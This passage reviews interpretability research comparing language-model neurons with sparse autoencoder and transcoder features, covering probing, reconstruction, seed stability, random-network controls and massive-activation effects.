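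Shabalin and Piotrowski made the comparison more favorable to neurons by counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units and keeping the strongest 32, 64 or 128 units on each token instead of ten. A fixed activation cutoff wouldn't have worked as well, because activations in some models grow with depth. In Qwen 3, the activation needed to be in the top group is about ten times larger in late layers than in early ones.

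They then replaced a model's MLPs with these pruned versions and compared the result with published transcoders. The neurons did badly at first. In Gemma 3 4B, the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, which means the pruned output was a worse estimate of the original MLP output than the average output vector.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect the normalisation step after each MLP in Gemma 3. A simplified calculation shows how it could have this effect. If normalisation gives the pruned output the same length $L$ as the full one, and the cosine similarity between them is $c$, then the squared error is

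$$2(1 - c)\,L^2$$

This exceeds $L^2$ when $c$ is below ½. Without normalisation, a pruned vector pointing in the same direction could be shorter and have a smaller error.

To correct for such effects, they trained one linear map per layer and applied it to the pruned output. The result still uses only the selected neurons. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and write direction $w_i$, then

$$W\sum_i a_i w_i = \sum_i a_i\,(W w_i)$$

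so the map simply gives each neuron a new write direction. With this correction, KL divergence from the original model fell below that of the transcoders, and the same happened in other models. The transcoders kept a much lower reconstruction error. Further additions to the neuron version, such as a direct connection from the layer's input, reduced its reconstruction error but not its KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no bearing on the model's behaviour.

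The comparison may favour the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map to achieve a low KL divergence as well as an accurate reconstruction, but they report no equivalent adjustment for the transcoders. SAEs trained to match a model's predictions cause much less extra loss than standard ones, so similar training might also improve transcoders considerably. The experiment does show that a few dozen neurons per layer contain enough information to reproduce much of the model's behaviour, once a linear map has adjusted their write directions.

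Another measure, the *replacement score*, is the share of the influence from input to output that passes through the chosen units rather than through the error they leave. At 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not.

### What probes can miss

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran the 113-task version of sparse probing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to one without it. With a single unit per task, neurons in Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.877 and transcoder features averaged 0.849. Neurons scored higher on 70 tasks, lower on 18 and about the same on 25. Neurons also scored higher in all the other models tested, though the gap shrank as the classifiers used more units.

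The tasks on which neurons did worse consistently involved detecting *bigrams*, specific pairs of words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test with 1,500 bigrams. The negative examples contained only one of the two words, so a unit that responded to any use of "security" would fail.

In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron for a bigram had an average AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.988 for the best transcoder feature. With eight units, the averages were 0.991 for neurons and 0.996 for transcoder features. Judging by these scores, neurons represent bigrams almost as well as the transcoder does.

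The results were very different when each bigram's best single unit from the first six layers was checked against the passage of ordinary web text that activated it most. That passage contained the bigram 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and never for neurons.

Both results can be true because the classifier is scored only on the examples in the test. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on "social security", 1 on either word alone and 10 on email addresses. If the test includes only the phrase and the single words, the neuron gets an AUC of 1. But it responds most strongly to email addresses, so someone who saw it fire in ordinary text would have little reason to think of social security. High probing scores therefore can't show that a unit is monosemantic, however reliable the test is in Chanin's sense.

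A transcoder doesn't necessarily have a dedicated feature for each bigram either. In Qwen 3 4B, the match rate was 0.6% for neurons and only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder. It rose to 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder, which trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the output on their own. The two transcoders had similar probe AUCs, which therefore didn't show this effect of the training method.

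The number of neurons may also matter. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 92,000 neurons per layer, nine times as many as Gemma 3 4B. Neurons in its routed experts matched their bigrams 20.1% of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of having more neurons from that of routing.

### Strong and weak activations

To compare monosemanticity more directly, Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test. They showed a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which of the two units a new passage activates. This should be easy if each unit responds to one recognisable thing. Guessing would be right half the time.

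Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages shown were those with the strongest activations. They did noticeably worse when the passages came from across the whole range of activations, especially if the researchers counted more neurons per token as active.

This limits what we can conclude from the replacement experiment. A neuron can be among the 64 strongest on a token without being near its own maximum. The pruned MLP also uses these moderate activations, which are harder to interpret. So only some of the activations that reproduce the model's predictions are as clear as a transcoder's.

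The strongest results in favour of dictionaries come from work on factual knowledge. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each fact, they switched off the units most associated with it and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Switching off features in the residual stream lowered it by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of switching off neurons. Switching off a single feature lowered it by about 60%, three times as much as switching off a single neuron.

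Part of this difference comes from where the units are, since a single feature in the residual stream can combine the outputs of many neurons in earlier layers. This can't be the whole explanation, because features from SAEs on the MLPs alone had an effect only about 10% smaller. The way Chen and colleagues removed features may also have exaggerated the features' importance. They replaced the original vector with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the chosen features, so some of the drop could come from reconstruction error. They removed neurons by setting their activations to zero, which introduces no such error.

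They also had a language model predict how strongly each unit would respond to a piece of text. The predictions correlated with the true activations at about 0.6 for features and 0.15 for neurons. Averaging lowers the neurons' score, since a fact can involve 20 or more neurons and the weaker ones score poorly. When Chen and colleagues compared units one at a time, the most active features scored about 0.7 and the most active neurons less than 0.4. This gap is still much bigger than the one Ye and colleagues found, probably because their test was only about whether a unit was active, whereas this one depends on how active it was. Neurons again did worse when weak and moderate activations counted.

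In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues selected units linked to five kinds of facts and varied how many of those facts were in the input. The features were nearly inactive when there were none and became more active as the share of facts rose. The neurons were active even without these facts, and their average activation changed little. Only the SAEs set weak activations to zero, so some activity in the neurons was expected, but this doesn't explain why they responded so weakly to the facts they were supposed to represent. Features also worked better than neurons for deleting invented private details, such as social security numbers, from the model, and did less damage to its other abilities.

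None of these experiments split neurons by sign, and a neuron that responds to one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative will look less specific than either half. Repeating the experiments with split neurons would show how much of the features' advantage on facts remains.

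## Which learned features reflect the network and which reflect the method

Neurons are part of the network, while dictionary features belong to a second network that researchers train afterwards. Many people still treat the features as parts of the first network. They argue, roughly, that the dictionary reconstructs the activations accurately from a few features at a time, and that many of those features respond to something a person can name. They think this would be a strange coincidence if the features had nothing to do with how the network works, so they conclude that the network probably uses them.

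Researchers can check how easily good test results could arise by coincidence by running the same tests on features known to be wrong, or on a network that has learned nothing useful.

### Accurate reconstructions from the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector from about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and L0.

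When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, where a feature counts as found if some learned direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. A BatchTopK SAE found only 3 but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

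An SAE can therefore be fairly accurate while getting nearly all of its features wrong. But this failure rate may not carry over to language models, because the test vectors had unusually few dimensions for their number of active entries. By the rule of thumb from the compressed sensing simulations, identifying 20 active entries among 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions even if the dictionary is already known, and these vectors had 100. The residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has many more dimensions than the rule requires for 50 active entries.

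Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues instead restricted what the SAE could learn. They trained three baselines on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and the second kept its encoder fixed in the same way. The third let each decoder direction move only within 37° of its starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

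In the main comparison, the baselines explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing facts by changing a few features.

Most of these near-ties come from the third baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature. Turning it 37° towards the feature gives a cosine similarity of 0.6, so this SAE can still learn a rough version of the features it needs. The stricter baselines did worse. With JumpReLU, the frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and the frozen encoder 60%. With BatchTopK, the frozen decoder scored about 0.6 on the editing test, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

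Scores on three of the four tests depend on what the SAE has learned, though less than one would like. Sparse probing scores barely do. At one setting, the SAE with a frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE at 0.70, and the SAE with a frozen encoder reached 0.65. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will track almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

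### Interpretable features in random networks

A transformer with random weights has learned no concepts, so any features an SAE finds in it can't be ones the network learned to use. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of each. In one version, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and redrew the rest. A third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

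Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Heap and colleagues scored the interpretability of 100 features per SAE by having a language model judge, from each feature's description, whether highlighted tokens were the ones that activate it. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones.

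The descriptions aren't wrong. One feature from an untrained model responds to the word "trainers", and it really does detect that word. Such features exist because every occurrence of a token enters the network as the same vector, and a random network largely preserves that regularity. If an input is a sparse combination $x = Dz$ of some dictionary's directions, then a random matrix $W$ turns it into

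$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

Applying a linear map to a sparse combination of dictionary vectors with code $z$ gives the same code in a different dictionary. A network's nonlinearities may even make the representation sparser. In small simulations, SAEs could describe the output of a random MLP with fewer active features than they needed for its input.

The scores don't measure how abstract the features are. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while features from the randomized models still responded to only one or a few tokens. Only trained models had many features that were easy to describe and active on a wide range of tokens. A feature that fires on many different words with a common meaning is therefore better evidence of learning than one that fires on a single word, even if both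 get the same score.

### Different features from different seeds

If training a dictionary finds the features that a network uses, training it again should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia 160M. The two SAEs trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm paired their features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. Paulo and Belrose called a feature shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

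By this rule, 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in none of the others.

Features that don't recur across runs can still be easy to interpret. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. On average, though, shared features scored higher.

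Two fairly benign explanations could account for the disagreement. The first is unfinished training, since the overlap grew as training went on. The second is that several dictionaries may describe the same activations equally well. Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a circle. Three arrows 120° apart describe them just as well if all three are turned by 60°. If one run learns the original set and another learns the turned set, no arrow has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any arrow in the other set, so the rule counts all of them as unshared even though both runs have found the same plane.

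In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, again with a cutoff of 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

More training reduced the share of unstable features, but that share had leveled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

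There is better evidence that some features are unstable because different dictionaries can be equally good. A classifier that learned to tell unstable directions from the rest in one SAE did nearly as well on SAEs from other seeds, so the unstable features occupy a similar region each time, though some overlap is inevitable because that region takes up around 60% of the available dimensions. In artificial data where 20 of 100 features shared a plane, those 20 had about a 25% chance of reappearing, while the others almost always did. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that equally good dictionaries explain every unstable feature in a real model.

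The training method also affects how many features are unstable. An SAE with an L1 penalty and about 62 active features had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64 active features. A dictionary may be stable simply because its training objective leaves less choice of features.

Unlike interpretability scores, feature stability distinguishes a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although many features still scored well for interpretability. In the trained model, removing unstable features did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones, even though stable features fire only about two and a half times as often.

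### How massive activations distort both tests

Outliers in the residual stream, known as massive activations, can put nearly all of its variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this distorts measurements of both accuracy and stability.

The effect on accuracy is simple arithmetic. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction, and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, then

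$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

In the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of variance outside the dominant direction, $1-w$, is about 1/890. An SAE trained there explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The published *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries are affected much less. The fraction of variance they leave unexplained outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the fraction they leave unexplained overall.

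To see the effect on stability, suppose the dominant direction is the first of three axes and the SAE has to reconstruct (6, 0, 0). One run might learn the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) and use each with strength 5. Another might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both reconstructions are perfect, but no direction in one run resembles any in the other. These features will also look very important, because deleting one from the first run leaves (3, 4, 0) or (3, −4, 0), which is half the original signal plus a large error that the deleted feature had cancelled.

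Delisle and Tan ranked features in GPT-2 by how much the model's loss rose when they deleted each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In four models, deleting only the part of a top feature that lies outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage, which fits the idea that deletion disrupts a cancellation.

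An L1 penalty discourages these pairs, because their strengths add up to 10 while a single feature along the first axis would need only 6. Adding a small penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features found in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or accuracy. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the share, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

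The distortion affects mainly the very top of the ranking. Over the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and stability, which is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding, also in GPT-2, that stable features are more important. Massive activations do not explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44–68% of all features had a match in another run.

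### Transcoder features that copy neurons

None of these controls compares a learned feature with a known part of the network. Transcoders allow this comparison because their features have the same form as the MLP's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if it closely matches one of these neurons. The feature's encoder must have a cosine similarity above a cutoff, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the sum or difference of the neuron's two read directions, and its decoder must pass the same cutoff with the neuron's write direction. Chance can't explain such matches, since the closest of 20,480 random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.1.

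The table gives their results for *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders with 262,144 features. The first two columns of figures are for one layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a cutoff of 0.6. The last two are averages over the first and second halves of the layers, with a cutoff of 0.7.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Activations, early half | Activations, late half |
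|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

On average, neuron features fire more than ten times as often as other features, so a small part of the dictionary can account for most of the activity. The steady rise from 58% to 83% may not be reliable, because it disappears in the last column. The gap between early and late layers appears under both cutoffs for the Gemma models, but in one Qwen transcoder the early layers had the larger share.

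In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires on about a third of the tokens its neuron fires on. The transcoder drops many of the neuron's weaker and more mixed activations, which may be part of why transcoder features are easier to describe.

Neuron features are also the ones that recur across seeds. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on that layer, with 64 active features and different seeds, and counted a feature as recurring only if both its encoder and decoder matched above 0.7. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

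| Dictionary size | Features found under both seeds | Of these, neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 91% | 1% |

The largest dictionary has about 22,000 stable features, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons when we count positive and negative sides separately. This is partly a coincidence, because fewer than half of the 22,000 are neuron features. The last two columns are more informative because they show that neuron features are almost always stable, while only a small fraction of the other features in a large dictionary are.

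These runs used about half a billion tokens, compared with the 8 billion that Paulo and Belrose used, and longer training might stabilise more of the other features. The result also depends on the method. With JumpReLU and 262,000 features, about 67,000 features recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 were stable without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features, which are the biggest gap in the argument that transcoders reliably find only neurons.

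### Same output, different computation

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output without computing it the same way. Suppose two input coordinates are equal throughout the data, and the MLP uses only the first while the transcoder uses only the second. Their outputs agree on all the data, but if we change the first coordinate alone, only the MLP's output changes.

The *Jacobian* records all such responses in a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each input coordinate on each output coordinate. In the example, the Jacobians are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of zero. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features,

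$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder direction and $d_i$ the decoder direction. We can therefore calculate how much any group of features contributes.

The published transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's Jacobian. Its neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, and all its other features together reached about 0.05. The transcoder can't score perfectly, because about 50 active features can't reproduce a matrix that may need up to 2,560 of them. But in late layers, the same number of the MLP's own neurons scored 0.1–0.2 higher than the transcoders.

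This result is the most direct evidence that many of the other features reflect the method. Short training runs can't explain it, because Shabalin and Piotrowski used a published dictionary here. However, the test covers only very small changes to the input, and its formula leaves out the jump in output when a JumpReLU feature crosses its threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test large interventions, and a feature that does badly on this test could still correctly predict the effect of one.

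Comparing features with their starting values hints at where the features that don't match a neuron come from. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoders of features that matched a neuron ended up almost at right angles to their random starting directions. For the rest, the median cosine similarity with the starting direction was 0.48, and some had barely moved, which would explain why another seed would produce different ones. In the one JumpReLU run with saved starting weights, however, most features that still fired had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

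The starting point of training affects how closely learned features match neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski started each encoder at a neuron's read direction plus a little noise, with the decoder at zero. After training, 92% of encoders had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. For decoders, the share rose from 12% to 93%. Training also converged faster and left fewer dead features. With 32 active features, the share of variance unexplained rose slightly, from 0.195 to 0.209, while the KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16.

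These high percentages aren't evidence that the network works neuron by neuron, because the researchers initialized the dictionary with the neuron directions. (Under the stricter rule, with a cutoff of 0.6 on both sides, about 69% of features in such a run still didn't qualify.) The experiment does show that two very different dictionaries can fit the layer about equally well. Neuron features that emerge from a random start are much better evidence that the network works neuron by neuron, since those directions were learned in training rather than supplied at the start.

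Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked SAEs trained on the same layer's MLP output, which are not given the MLP's input. They counted a feature as a match if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with one neuron's write direction. Only 4.4% of features matched, but these made up 19% of activations. Between two seeds, 83% of the matching features recurred, compared with 1.2% of the others. The MLP output is a sum of write directions, so part of the correct dictionary is known, which is rare, and the SAE recovered some of that part.

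The main results come from dense models (those without routed experts) and single-layer transcoders. In a preliminary test on a mixture-of-experts model, 15.8% of transcoder features were neuron features. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers tended to match neurons less well.

### Features made of several neurons

A feature can reflect the network even if it matches no single neuron. The network could represent a concept with several neurons together, and a dictionary could find that combination when examining neurons individually would miss it. The bigram features are one candidate, since some transcoder features activated most strongly on text containing the right pair of words, while neurons did not.

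Three layer-22 neurons respond when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". One fires on "red" but also on "transparent". Another fires on many colours and on the word "color". The third fires on words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". Each neuron is ambiguous alone, but they have red in common.

A TopK transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained contained two features that fire only on "red" and don't count as neuron features. They rebuilt one feature's decoder from four neurons' write directions, mainly those of the red-or-transparent neuron and the colour neuron, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the red-or-transparent neuron alone. Deleting those two neurons also affected the model's prediction of "red", so the feature combines parts the model uses here. But the *Gemma Scope 2* transcoder for the same layer had only neuron features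 in this circuit, and one of them fired on both "red" and "transparent", as its neuron does. Whether a red-only feature appears therefore depends on the dictionary, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

Addition in Llama 3.1 8B provides a causal test. Earlier work traced it to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing them cuts accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a published transcoder for that layer, 87 features write to the same part of the output space as these neurons. Of these features, 63 closely match the neurons' write directions and the other 24 match less well.

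Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are probably artefacts of incomplete training, but if the 24 did nothing, removing all 87 should have left accuracy at about 75%. More likely, the 24 carry part of the same signal as the 63, and the model can do without that part only while the 63 are intact.

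### Features that persist across dictionary sizes

Another way to look for real features is to change the size of the dictionary and keep the features that still appear. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect some in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every representation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$, and that these directions are distinct enough for the components of each sum to be recovered. If the inputs are varied enough to include every combination of $K$ features, then no other dictionary describes them exactly with fewer active features. Any dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries needs at least $2K$ active features on some input. They call the directions in this most efficient dictionary *atomic*.

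A second theorem covers real dictionaries, which are too small and only approximate. Under further assumptions about the data, and with a suitable L0, a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common atomic features, and larger dictionaries recover more. Many features of a small dictionary should therefore also appear in every larger one.

The prediction did well on two large text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 entries had matches in the SAEs of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further, as the theory also predicts.

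These results make persistent features better candidates for atomic features than features that appear in only one dictionary. They don't prove that atomic features exist, because the first theorem assumes a sparse linear structure. It is unclear how well the idea transfers to MLP layers. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, making the dictionary about 32 times larger raised the number of features found under both seeds only from 9,800 to 22,000, a smaller increase than the theory would lead us to hope for. But they kept L0 at 64 throughout, and Peng and colleagues stress that recovery depends on choosing L0 well.
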